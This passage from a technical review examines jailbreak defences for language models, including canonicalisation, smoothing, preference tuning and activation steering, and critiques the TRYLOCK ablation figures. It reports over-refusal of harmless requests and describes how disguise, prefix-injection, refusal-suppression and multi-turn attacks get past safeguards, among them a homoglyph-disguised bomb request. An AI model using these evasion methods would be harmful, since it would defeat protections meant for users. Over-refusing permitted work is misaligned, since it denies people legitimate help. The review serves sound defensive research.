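An operator can also use the disguise as a warning sign. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the canonical version, logging every character the canonicaliser dropped or replaced, and raising an alert if it removed control or formatting characters. A non-joiner in ordinary Persian text would trigger the same alert, so this approach also needs exceptions for particular languages.

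### What happens when the letters are plain again

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives a way to estimate what a perfect look-alike table would achieve. The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching topics from JailbreakBench, wrote them in look-alike letters, and put each one in a typical attack template, which announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it. They also tested the same template with ordinary letters, which is what the model would receive from a perfect canonicaliser. Each cell in the results table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

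| Model | Template with look-alike letters | Template with ordinary letters | Plain request, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 99 | 99 / 83 | 93 / 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 / 33 | 92 / 12 | 93 / 11 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93 / 50 | 98 / 46 | 96 / 16 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 91 / 64 | 60 / 12 | 37 / 1 |

Restoring the letters would make all four models refuse fewer of these harmless requests, with large reductions for Qwen and Mistral. It would help Llama much less, because the template alone made Llama refuse 83% of them.

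The effect on safety depends on the model. Three models refused slightly more harmful requests with ordinary letters, but Mistral refused far fewer, 60% instead of 91%. Mistral refuses only 37% of these requests when they are plainly worded, and much of its higher refusal rate came from refusing text that looked strange. TRYLOCK protects this same model, so canonicalisation could make the unprotected model answer more harmful requests, although Zhang and colleagues measured refusals, not harmful answers.

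The case for canonicalisation is stronger with mathematical bold letters, which NFKC can restore to plain text by itself. Tülu refused only 44% of harmful requests written in bold letters and Llama only 59%, although both refused more than 90% of the same requests in plain text.

Preference tuning did not remove the need for canonicalisation. Tülu's developers published the model at successive stages of training, one of which used DPO. Between the first and last stages, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike letters. Both gaps grew by about the same amount, so the model remained much worse at telling harmful from harmless requests when they were written in look-alike letters.

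There is also some evidence against canonicalising the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that its detector did better when it was trained on raw text and only the test text was cleaned. Cleaning the training text had removed the disguised examples the detector could learn from. The same could happen in preference tuning, leaving the model less protected against any disguise the canonicaliser missed.

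### Paraphrasing, retokenisation and random changes

Exact canonicalisation gives the same output every time and needs no extra language model. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which tested attacks hidden in retrieved web pages, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time. It mainly reduced attacks that used zero-width characters, but could miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code.

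Other input defences try to disrupt an attack without recovering the original text. In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the request. This can destroy a gibberish suffix, but it can also alter a quotation, a line of code or another detail that the user needs. Retokenisation keeps the characters but splits them into different tokens, so an optimised suffix no longer has the token sequence that the attacker's search found. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) credits early tests of both to Jain and colleagues, who found such simple defences effective because attackers needed so much computation to optimise text against them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which rephrasing a prompt, or translating it into another language and back, cut attack success by 60% to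 80%.

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Using N copies takes about N times as much compute. Voting helps only if the changes usually break the attack. If an attack survives in each of five copies independently with probability 0.3, it wins the vote about 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.7, it wins about 84% of the time, so voting is worse than using one altered copy. Random changes usually break a gibberish suffix, but a role-play request can remain clear despite a few typing errors.

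*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a similar limit for SemanticSmooth, which votes over five paraphrases. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the scrambling attack's success rate from 11.3% to 3.7% on a single try. With 100 tries, the attack still succeeded on 67% of requests, compared with 89% without a defence. A code-completion attack's success rate barely changed, from 95% to 93%. SemanticSmooth did better on Gemma-2-9B, where it cut the code attack's success rate from 97% to 54%.

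These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the judge that SemanticSmooth uses for its vote received the original harmful request without the disguise. A real operator would not have that request.

### Harmful requests in plain words

None of the exact rules changes the meaning of a request in ordinary English. The code-completion attack is also ordinary text, and Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 97% of requests with their canonicaliser and 95% without it. When Thornton added canonicalisation to the rest of TRYLOCK, all five attacks that relied on ambiguous wording, such as claiming to need instructions as research for a novel, still worked. Canonicalisation also does not translate text, so a harmful request in Zulu reaches the model in Zulu.

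## A full stack taken apart: the TRYLOCK ablation

TRYLOCK adds canonicalisation, preference tuning and gated steering to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open chat model. Thornton, who published the system in January 2026, tested several of its parts alone and in combination on the same prompts. This kind of test, called an ablation, can show whether defence layers add protection, duplicate one another or interfere. Here, steering and tuning seem to reinforce each other at one steering strength and interfere at another. But some of the published numbers are inconsistent with each other, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

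### What happens to a prompt

The canonicaliser first standardises characters, replaces look-alike letters and decodes text in formats such as Base64, all in under a millisecond. A classifier then labels the prompt as safe, suspicious or an attack. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, nearly half the size of the model it protects. The label sets the steering strength α, which is 0.5 for safe prompts, 1.5 for suspicious ones and 2.5 for attacks.

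The tuned Mistral model then answers. Thornton trained it with DPO (β = 0.1) on 2,349 answer pairs and changed only the attention weights. The preferred answer in each pair is a refusal. While the model runs, the system adds a steering vector at the eight even-numbered layers from 12 to 26.

Thornton made the vectors in the usual way, by subtracting the tuned model's average activations on 100 attack prompts from those on 100 paired safe prompts.

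Because the vectors keep their original length, α = 1 moves the average attack prompt in the sample to the average safe prompt at the first steered model layer, and α = 2 moves it twice as far. Thornton calls α = 1 mild steering, but a shift of that size at eight successive model layers is a large intervention.

Most of the added response time comes from the classifier. Steering raises the average from 120 to 132 milliseconds, and the classifier raises it to 180. Memory use grows from 14 to 18 gigabytes.

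### The prompts and the judges

The test set has 249 attacks and 50 harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request for a fictional heist story. The attack categories include role-play, injected instructions, encodings, odd spellings and multi-turn escalation, but not optimised suffixes. The attacks come from the same collection as the training data, part of which Thornton generated by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for variations, so the test measures how well TRYLOCK handles familiar kinds of attack. Thornton also used results on these test prompts to choose α = 2.0 as the best fixed strength, which probably inflates the results at that strength slightly.

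The model gave one answer to each prompt, always picking its most likely next token. The results therefore don't show what an attacker could achieve by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

Three judges scored the answers: a check for compliant phrases such as "Step 1:", a count of harmful keywords, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful if any of them flagged the answer. Requiring two of the three to agree lowered the ASR from 46.5% to 41.0% without a defence and from 8.0% to 6.4% with tuning, steering and the classifier. The choice of rule therefore matters little for the comparison between the defended and undefended model.

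Thornton and a security researcher also labelled 75 answers by hand to check the judges, but the published results of that check cannot be right. They list three false alarms for the combined judges, five for Claude alone and nine for the phrase list alone. If the combination flags an answer whenever any one judge does, it must repeat every judge's false alarms, so it should have at least nine.

The over-refusal rates look too high. Thornton found that the undefended model refused 28% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that it refused only 1% of them. The judging may explain the gap, because a single judge could label an answer a refusal, and a helpful answer that opens with a disclaimer might be labelled one. Comparisons between configurations are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided that the judges make similar errors across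 configurations.

### The ablation

All figures in the table are percentages. "Steering" without further detail means a fixed α of 2.0, and a dash means Thornton reports no result.

| Defence | ASR, main test | Over-refusal, main test | ASR, JailbreakBench | Over-refusal, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 34 | 52 | 28 |
| DPO | 39.8 | 44 | 44 | 36 |
| Steering | 22.5 | 58 | – | – |
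| Classifier used as a filter | 28.1 | 52 | – | – |
| DPO + classifier as a filter | 24.1 | 46 | – | – |
| DPO + steering | 8.0 | 60 | 11 | 54 |
| DPO + steering, α set by classifier | 8.0 | 48 | 11 | 46 |
| The same + canonicalisation | 5.6 | 48 | – | – |

DPO did little by itself. It stopped about 17 of the 249 attacks and made the model refuse five more of the 50 harmless requests. The 95% confidence intervals for the ASR overlap widely, at 33.7–45.8% with DPO and 40.2–52.6% without it. The rise in over-refusal is unsurprising because every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal.

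Steering was much more effective, roughly halving the ASR, but it also caused many more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 17 to 29 out of 50. Adding DPO to steering cut the ASR by almost two thirds, with only one more refusal.

Results on JailbreakBench follow the same pattern, which is some evidence that the effect is not confined to one set of prompts. Thornton describes this benchmark as unused during development, but also lists 75 of its jailbreaks among the sources of the TRYLOCK dataset, so the trained components may have already seen some of it.

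The gains also varied by type of attack. With DPO and steering, the ASR fell from 54.9% to 3.9% for disguised text and from 66.0% to 8.0% for indirect injection, a category that includes role-play. It fell less for attacks involving tools or agents, from 38.3% to 12.8%, and for direct harmful requests, from 22.0% to 8.0%.

### More protection than multiplication predicts

If DPO and steering each stopped a fixed share of attacks, independently of the other, their reductions would multiply. DPO alone left 39.8/46.5 of the original successes and steering alone left 22.5/46.5, so the prediction for the pair is:

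46.5% × (39.8 / 46.5) × (22.5 / 46.5) = 19.3%

The reported figure is 8.0%, or 20 successful attacks instead of the predicted 48. The toy model from the theory section, in which each defence shifts an internal refusal score and the shifts add up, predicts about 18%. At this steering strength, the two defences seem to work better together than either simple model predicts.

Thornton argues that the defence layers complement each other because the gains do not shrink as layers are added. DPO contributes 6.7 percentage points, and steering then contributes 31.8. But these gains depend on the order in which the layers are added. If steering comes first, it contributes 24.0 points, and DPO then contributes 14.5, more than twice what it achieved alone. The comparison with 19.3% does not depend on the order.

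The combined result may be strong partly because Thornton computed the steering vectors on the tuned model. If the test of steering alone used the same vectors on the untuned model, they may have suited it less well. The ablation would then understate what steering can do by itself and overstate how much the combination adds. A fair comparison would use vectors computed separately for each model.

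In two of the configurations, the classifier acted as a filter, blocking prompts instead of setting the steering strength. Multiplying the separate effects of DPO and this filter gives an ASR of 24.1% for the combination, exactly the published figure. DPO and the filter therefore behaved as if they were independent, unlike DPO and steering.

### What changes with steering strength

Thornton also varied α on the tuned model, running the whole test set at every strength. The next table shows the results beside those for the prompts that the classifier sent to each of its three strengths.

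| α | ASR in the sweep | Over-refusal in the sweep | ASR for prompts sent here | Over-refusal for prompts sent here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8% | 44% | – | – |
| 0.5 | – | – | 17.8% (8 of 45) | 22.2% (4 of 18) |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 26% | – | – |
| 1.5 | – | – | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 54.5% (12 of 22) |
| 2.0 | 8.0% | 60% | – | – |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 98% | 5.3% (8 of 152) | 80.0% (8 of 10) |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 100% | – | – |

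Surprisingly, steering at α = 1.0 raised the ASR by about 20 percentage points, making the model less safe than with no defence. Steering for other purposes can also make a model easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports higher jailbreak success on Llama-2-7B-Chat with vectors meant to make it more compliant or to make it answer in JSON.

Thornton offers three hypotheses but acknowledges having no definitive evidence for any of them. One is that a vector of this strength makes the model's decision unstable because it disturbs the decision without pushing it firmly towards refusal. Instability alone would probably cause errors in both directions. But the model complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests (its over-refusal rate was 26%, against 34% for the undefended model), which looks more like a consistent push towards compliance.

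Another hypothesis is that steering damages the refusal behaviour that DPO trained, without replacing it. This could explain a return to the original ASR of 46.5%, but not a rise to 59.4%. Steering must also have weakened refusals that the model made before DPO.

The remaining hypothesis is that steering has a threshold strength of about 1.5, below which it harms safety and above which it helps. This mostly restates the result, but Thornton also suggests a possible mechanism, that steering competes with the refusal behaviour learned through DPO.

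To support the idea of interference, Thornton measured the size of the steering vector's contribution at different depths. In layers 16 to 20 it was 0.18 at α = 0.5, 0.08 at α = 1.0 and 0.52 at α = 1.5. In layers 22 to 26 it peaked at α = 1.0. The vector grows in proportion to α, so the dip in layers 16 to 20 must come from changes in the residual stream that Thornton compared it with. These changes may be a sign of interference, but the measurement doesn't link them to DPO.

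Thornton tested steering without DPO only at α = 2.0, so the ablation lacks a control sweep of α on the untuned model. If α = 1.0 also raises that model's ASR, the problem lies in the steering vector and not in a conflict with preference tuning.

Thornton also treats the dip as evidence that the vector captures a real boundary between safe and harmful requests, arguing that a vector which merely encoded the presence of an instruction to refuse would make the model steadily safer as α increased. That doesn't follow, because if steering interferes with trained refusal, the curve could dip whatever the vector encodes.

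### Two untested strengths

The sweep has no results for 0.5 or 1.5, two of the three strengths that the classifier uses. Thornton nevertheless places the danger zone strictly between these values, where the sweep has only one measured point. The same passage recommends a strength of at most 0.5 or at least 2.0, but the classifier uses 1.5 for suspicious prompts.

The classifier's results suggest that both strengths work well but are hard to reconcile with the sweep. As a filter, the classifier must have blocked only prompts it labelled as attacks. If it had also blocked those labelled suspicious, at most 45 of the 249 attacks (18.1%) could have succeeded, which is below both of the filter's published ASRs. It therefore let 97 attacks through to the model.

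With DPO and no steering, 60 of those 97 attacks succeeded. When the same attacks received steering at 0.5 or 1.5, only 11 did. The published figures imply that steering helped a great deal at 0.5 and 1.5 but did serious harm at 1.0. That pattern is possible, but an error in one of the runs is at least as plausible.

The results at α = 2.5 contradict each other. In the sweep, no attack succeeded at this strength, but eight of the attacks that the classifier assigned to this strength succeeded. The results for harmless requests also conflict. In the sweep, the model refused 98% of the 50 requests, answering only one, but with the classifier it answered two of the ten assigned to this strength.

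Chance cannot easily explain this, because the model always chose its most likely next token, so the same prompt, weights and steering strength should give the same answer. If the sweep's results are right, the stack with the classifier should have an ASR of 4.4%, not 8.0%, and an over-refusal rate of at least 50%, not 48%. If the classifier's results are right, fixed steering at 2.5 does not stop every attack.

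Even a genuine ASR of 0% would need a check on the quality of the answers, because a model that produces broken text can also have a low ASR. Thornton did not measure answer quality. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-27B was steered at a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 answers passed a coherence test, and only 4 passed at a strength of 5. Those strengths are not comparable with Thornton's, because the vectors and models differ.

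### What the classifier adds

The classifier is meant to spare harmless requests from strong steering. It lowered over-refusal from 60% to 48%, a difference of six prompts on a test set of 50, with no reported change in ASR. If it removed six refusals and added none, a change that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it removed seven and added one, the chance would be 7%. The fall from 54% to 46% on JailbreakBench is also small, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

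The classifier is not very accurate. It labelled only 18 of the 50 harmless requests as safe, and labelled 10 as attacks. Of the attacks, it labelled 152 correctly, 52 as suspicious and 45 as safe. It labelled 7% of plain harmful requests as safe, compared with 29% of encoded attacks and 25% of multi-turn attacks.

These errors matter because they determine how much steering an attack receives. Attacks labelled safe succeeded 17.8% of the time, more than three times as often as those labelled attacks. Used as a filter, the classifier blocked 61% of all attacks but cut the ASR by only 40%, because it disproportionately caught attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

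Thornton reports two incompatible figures for the classifier's precision, the share of prompts labelled as attacks that really are attacks. The summary table gives 62%, while the detailed counts give 152 out of 162, or 94%. The summary table also includes a score for recognising suspicious prompts, but the detailed counts include no prompts whose true label is "suspicious". The two tables may describe different test sets.

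The classifier's training data are also unclear. The published breakdown assigns all 2,939 prompts in the dataset to types of attack, but that total includes the test set and its 50 harmless requests, so the breakdown must contain an error. It also doesn't show how many harmless examples the classifier was trained on. A shortage of them could help explain why it recognises so few harmless requests.

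### Canonicalisation after the fact

Thornton added the canonicaliser last, after studying the attacks that had got past the rest of the stack. One of these, a request for bomb-making instructions, replaced "H" with a Greek capital eta and the "o" in "bomb" with a Cyrillic "о". The classifier labelled it safe, and the model complied.

| Reason for failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New encodings and look-alike characters | 8 | 1 |
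| Multi-turn escalation | 6 | 4 |
| Ambiguous requests | 5 | 5 |
| Classifier errors | 3 | 2 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

The canonicaliser stopped seven of the eight disguised attacks, as one would expect from rules written with those attacks in view, so the result does not show how it would handle new disguises. All 14 remaining successes come from the original 24. Either canonicalisation made no other attack succeed, or Thornton did not retest the rest. The difference matters because decoding can make a harmful request easier for the model to follow.

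Part of the improvement may also come from compensating for the classifier's mistakes. At a fixed α of 2.0, disguised text had an ASR of 3.9%, or about two successful attacks. When the classifier chose α, eight attacks with encodings or look-alike characters succeeded. If the two categories are comparable, the classifier gave some disguised attacks too little steering, and the canonicaliser made up for it. Thornton did not test canonicalisation with fixed steering, so the ablation does not show how much canonicalisation would add there.

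### A risk score that misses gradual escalation

The update that added the canonicaliser also introduced a score for multi-turn attacks. At each turn t, the system combines the previous score with the risk of the current message:

Rₜ = 0.7 × Rₜ₋₁ + rₜ

The value of r is 0 for a message labelled safe, 0.5 for a suspicious one and 1 for an attack. If R exceeds 1.5, the system treats the current message as an attack whatever its label, which raises α to 2.5.

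Thornton designed the score for conversations in which each message looks harmless. One example starts with chemistry experiments and, after three safe messages, ends with an attack that asks for the proportions of an explosive.

| Labels in order | Score after each message | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe, attack | 0, 0, 0, 1.0 | None |
| Attack, attack | 1.0, 1.7 | None, because the message already has the attack label |
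| Attack, attack, suspicious | 1.0, 1.7, 1.69 | Raises α from 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Attack, attack, attack, safe | 1.0, 1.7, 2.19, 1.53 | Raises α from 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Suspicious, seven times | 0.5, 0.85, 1.10, 1.27, 1.39, 1.47, 1.53 | Raises α from 1.5 to 2.5 at the seventh message |

The override never fires in Thornton's example. Safe messages add nothing to the score, so a conversation in which the classifier labels every message safe stays at zero however long it runs. The rule can overrule a safe label after three attack labels in a row at the earliest. A run of suspicious messages needs seven turns to have the same effect, but the synthetic conversations in the dataset have only two to five.

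The score therefore records earlier obvious attacks. That could stop a user who tries several blatant requests and then a subtler one, but it does not address gradual escalation. The two multi-turn failures that disappeared may have involved earlier suspicious messages, or the canonicaliser may have changed how the classifier labelled them. To detect the pattern in the example, the classifier would need to read the whole conversation, which Thornton suggests as future work.

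### Counts that do not match

The number of successful attacks before canonicalisation is uncertain. The ASR of 8.0% corresponds to 20 of the 249 attacks, but the failure list contains 24 and the classifier's three groups together contain 19, which would imply ASRs of 9.6% and 7.6%.

Thornton likely divided the 24 by all 299 prompts, including the harmless ones, which gives 8.0%. The baseline of 46.5% gives some support to this, because it matches 139 of 299 prompts but no whole number out of 249. However, the final figure of 5.6% is 14 out of 249. If the count of 24 is right, canonicalisation and the risk score together cut the ASR from 9.6% to 5.6%, a larger drop than the published one. Only seven of the ten attacks stopped were disguised text, which would account for 2.8 percentage points of the drop.

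The "36%" credited to steering has two meanings. In the table of individual contributions, it is the share of all attacks that only steering blocked (89 of 249). In the abstract, it is the share of the attacks missed by DPO that steering then blocked. Calculated from the attack success rates, that second share is about 80%, because DPO alone let 99 attacks through and DPO with steering let 20 through.

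The table of contributions is also inconsistent, which makes it unreliable as evidence of how far the defences overlap. It lists 79 attacks that were blocked by both steering and at least one other layer. But it lists only 45 such shared attacks for DPO and 13 for canonicalisation, so steering could share at most 58 with them.

The table comparing which layers to steer also contains errors. It suggests that steering more layers steadily trades usefulness for safety, with an ASR of 14.5% and an over-refusal rate of 52% for two layers, and 7.6% and 78% for all 32. However, the over-refusal rates of 45%, 55% and 61% reported for other settings are impossible, because with 50 prompts each refusal adds two percentage points.

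### How far to trust the result

The most credible finding is that strong steering combined with DPO greatly reduced the success of these attacks. Whether 19, 20 or 24 attacks succeeded, the number is far below the roughly 116 that succeeded without a defence, and JailbreakBench shows a drop of similar size. The increase in refusals is also credible, since the model refused more often on both test sets. If the judges counted correctly, the system refuses about half of such harmless requests, too many for an operator to reasonably deploy it.

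The results support only a tentative conclusion that DPO and steering reinforce each other. The gap between 8.0% and 19.3% is too large for the counting errors to explain, but it depends on a single test of steering alone, which may have used vectors made for another model. The rise in ASR at α = 1.0 is a good reason to test every steering strength before using it. It is not yet good evidence that preference tuning and steering interfere with each other, because the untuned model was never tested the same way.

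Canonicalisation has the least support as a separate defence layer. Thornton tested it only as an addition to the complete stack, on failures that had guided its design.

No correction or independent replication appears to have settled these questions, and the preprint's record lists a single version, dated 6 January 2026. The *Security Policy* that accompanies TRYLOCK's code recommends α = 1.0 as a "balanced" setting, with 85–90% protection and fewer than 5% false positives. In the sweep, however, that setting had the highest ASR and refused 26% of the harmless requests, so following the policy without testing it might make the model less safe.

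Vauban's *Steering*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit, adopts the idea of a danger zone but reports no measurements of its own. It describes the problem as steering too hard and advises reducing α, but in Thornton's sweep the attacks stopped succeeding when α was increased.

Thornton has released the adapter, the steering vectors, the classifier and the dataset, so other researchers could check most of this on a single GPU. The most useful experiment would test the tuned and untuned models at steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, with vectors computed for each model and the same judge throughout.

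## Experiments on interference between steering and trained refusal

Thornton's ablation covered only one model and one set of vectors, so it cannot show whether the higher attack success rate at α = 1.0 was specific to that system or is a general risk of steering. Other researchers have steered safety-trained models for purposes unrelated to refusal and measured how this changed the success rate of jailbreaks.

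### Vectors for unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made steering vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each trait, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions with each of the two answer letters appended, and averaged the difference between the activations at the letter. They added the vectors, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, to the activations of Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

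Each request came in three forms: plain, with an instruction to begin the answer with a given agreeable sentence (prefix injection), and with an instruction not to apologise or use words such as "cannot" (refusal suppression). On plain requests, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points. Its effect was much larger under the two simple attacks, where the biggest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

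A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate (ASR), as one might expect, but steering towards either coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while a self-awareness vector that raised the ASR made them refuse fewer. The vectors behaved as if each also steered the model towards or away from refusal.

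### How much the refusal direction explains

To test this, Li and colleagues extracted each model's refusal direction r̂ with Arditi and colleagues' recipe and measured its cosine similarity to each trait vector v. They summarised a vector's effect on safety as a slope and fitted a straight line for each model:

slope = [ASR(α = 1.5) − ASR(α = −1.5)] / 3

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + error

Similarity to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in the slope under prefix injection in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. It explained 61% to 92% on plain requests and 64% to 98% under refusal suppression, where Qwen 3B followed the same pattern as the other models.

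The coefficient γ₁ ranged from −36.5 for Llama 2 7B to −193.4 for Qwen 32B among the five models where the relationship held under prefix injection. A vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.1 would therefore raise the ASR by about 4 points per unit of α on Llama and about 19 on Qwen, compared with a vector at right angles to that direction. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. They may be right, but differences in vector length could also contribute, because the cosine ignores length and a longer vector changes the activations more at the same α.

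Each regression has only nine points. The slope also uses only the two extreme strengths, so it would miss an ASR that rose at moderate strength and fell again at high strength, which is the pattern Thornton reported.

A correlation this strong suggests a simple repair, which is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

v⊥ = v − (r̂ᵀv)r̂

Removing that part, which leaves v⊥, reduced the average change in ASR by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Similarity to the refusal direction predicts the damage well, but most of the damage has another cause.

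Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. The first explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that quite different refusal vectors work through the same connections. A trait vector could overlap with several such directions, and its cosine similarity with one would then indicate its overlap with the others.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON

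The traits in that study mostly interest researchers. *Steering Externalities* examined two behaviours that developers might want: fewer refusals of harmless requests and answers in JSON. The compliance vector, used to reduce refusals, is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so some loss of safety was predictable, but the loss was large. On 400 plainly worded HarmBench requests, it raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%.

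The JSON result is more informative because the vector has no obvious connection with refusal. It is the average difference between prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Against CoP, an attack in which an AI agent combines several persuasion strategies, the JSON vector raised the ASR from 77% to 88.75%, and the compliance vector raised it to 95%.

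One explanation is that both vectors changed the model's output probabilities most at the start of the answer, and Qi and colleagues found that much of a model's safety depends on the first few tokens. A model that has begun to write a JSON object has already skipped its usual opening refusal.

Suppose the model refuses when a score w · h is high enough, where h is its activation. Steering adds αv to h, which changes the score by α(w · v), so a vector with a negative w · v can make the model treat a harmful request as harmless. On the paper's two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, JSON steering moved 58.2% of harmful prompts to the harmless side. This is weak evidence because the researchers drew the boundary on the map itself, and such maps distort distances.

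### Separating the safety cost from the purpose

The failure of the simple repair left open whether a vector's safety cost is inseparable from its purpose. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that it mostly is not. They searched for the harmful component instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. For each vector, they trained a direction to subtract, with three aims:

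- On harmful prompts, words typical of refusals should be at least as likely as without steering.
- On prompts about the trait, the model's output should stay close to what the original vector produces.
- On harmless prompts, refusal words should not become more likely.

The experiments tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in the training. The table gives the average percentage ASR at α = 1.

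| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original vectors' effect on the trait, averaged by model. Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering. An operator who steers for style as well as safety could therefore correct the style vector before adding it to the stack. Cosine similarities between the learned directions for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so each vector would probably need its own correction.

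With the corrected vectors, the ASR on both Qwen models fell below the level without steering, so the correction must have added some protection of its own. It can easily add too much protection. When Li and Kasneci dropped the second and third aims for the corrigibility vector on Llama, the over-refusal rate rose by 50 percentage points.

### Preference tuning as a shift along one direction

These experiments changed the activations of models that had already completed safety training. Preference tuning might itself amount to a similar change. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) present this argument in *MetaSteer* and credit it to *D-STEER* (Raina et al., 2025).

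Just before choosing a token, the model has a final activation h. It scores each candidate token y by multiplying h with that token's output vector e(y), and converts the scores into probabilities. When the log-probabilities of two tokens are subtracted, the conversion factor cancels:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · [e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)]

DPO trains the model to widen this gap. The quickest way to widen it by changing h is to move h along e(y⁺) − e(y⁻). If that direction is roughly the same for every training pair, the tuned model's activation is approximately the old one plus a fixed shift:

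h(tuned) ≈ h(original) + κd

Here d is the shared direction and κ is the size of the shift. This has the same form as adding a steering vector.

The equation for the gap is exact, but treating the shift as shared across pairs is an approximation. Jafari and colleagues point out that different pairs can have different tokens and therefore different directions. For whole answers, the equation applies only at the token where the two answers first differ. The fixed shift also assumes that the model is locally linear. A shared direction is more plausible than usual in safety training, because many refusals open with the same few words and many harmful answers open by agreeing.

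DPO also changes weights, and a weight change affects different prompts differently. Jafari and colleagues show this for adapters on the attention weights, the part of the model that Thornton tuned. Such an adapter changes how much one token attends to another by an amount that depends on both tokens. For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues compared the average shift in activations from DPO-trained adapters with an ordinary steering vector. The shift and the vector agreed better for broad changes, such as switching language or format, than for subtler ones, such as reframing an argument.

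If the approximation held for refusal, DPO and steering would partly do the same job. In the toy model from the theory section, where the model refuses when a score is above zero, the score becomes:

score = original score + κ(w · d) + α(w · v)

If only the total shift matters, an operator could replace preference tuning with a larger steering strength α and get the same mix of blocked attacks and refused harmless requests. The best α would also be lower after tuning. On Thornton's figures, DPO alone moved the attack scores about as far as raising α by 0.5 would, assuming the effect of steering is proportional to α, so the best α should fall by about 0.5. As α grows, the attack success rate should either only rise or only fall.

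If DPO adds the same κd to every prompt, a steering vector computed on the tuned model would be identical to one computed on the original, because the shift cancels when a researcher subtracts one average from another.

Thornton's results do not fit this account well. The ASR of DPO with steering at α = 2.0 was well below what adding the shifts predicts. The same bell-curve calculation gives an over-refusal rate of 68%, only four prompts more than the reported 60%. A mismatch between the steering vectors and the untuned model could explain the low ASR, but a uniform shift would not cause one. The ASR also did not consistently rise or fall as α grew.

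Thornton's preferred answers are all refusals of attacks, so a shift that is larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones is more realistic. Such a shift would change the steering vector. Comparing vectors computed before and after DPO would test this directly, without jailbreaks or a judge.

### Training after steering

The order of the two steps matters if either one can undo the other. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a steering effect into the weights of five models and then trained them further. One of the effects was the removal of refusal. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they took out the refusal direction d, completely in the Llama models and partly in the other two:

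W′ = W − ddᵀW

Steering cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset then raised it to 61%, undoing 69% of the steering effect on average. After RLHF, the refusal rate was only 7%, a 2% loss of the steering effect. The effect of fine-tuning varied widely between models. It fully restored refusal in SOLAR-10.7B, while Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the steering effect.

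The supervised and reinforcement learning runs used different data and settings. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the methods on this basis, so we cannot conclude that reinforcement learning weakens steering less. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were explicit refusals, which taught the model directly to refuse. In the RLHF runs, the model saw only the prompts and received low rewards for harmful answers, which is a much sparser signal. Steering also made answers shorter, and supervised training weakened this second effect less than the first, leaving 73% of it on average. The supervised dataset contained little that opposed shorter answers.

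Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run, even when the models began refusing again. They must therefore have learned to refuse by some route that avoided the edited direction. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering along that direction would no longer control the recovered refusal, but they did not test this.

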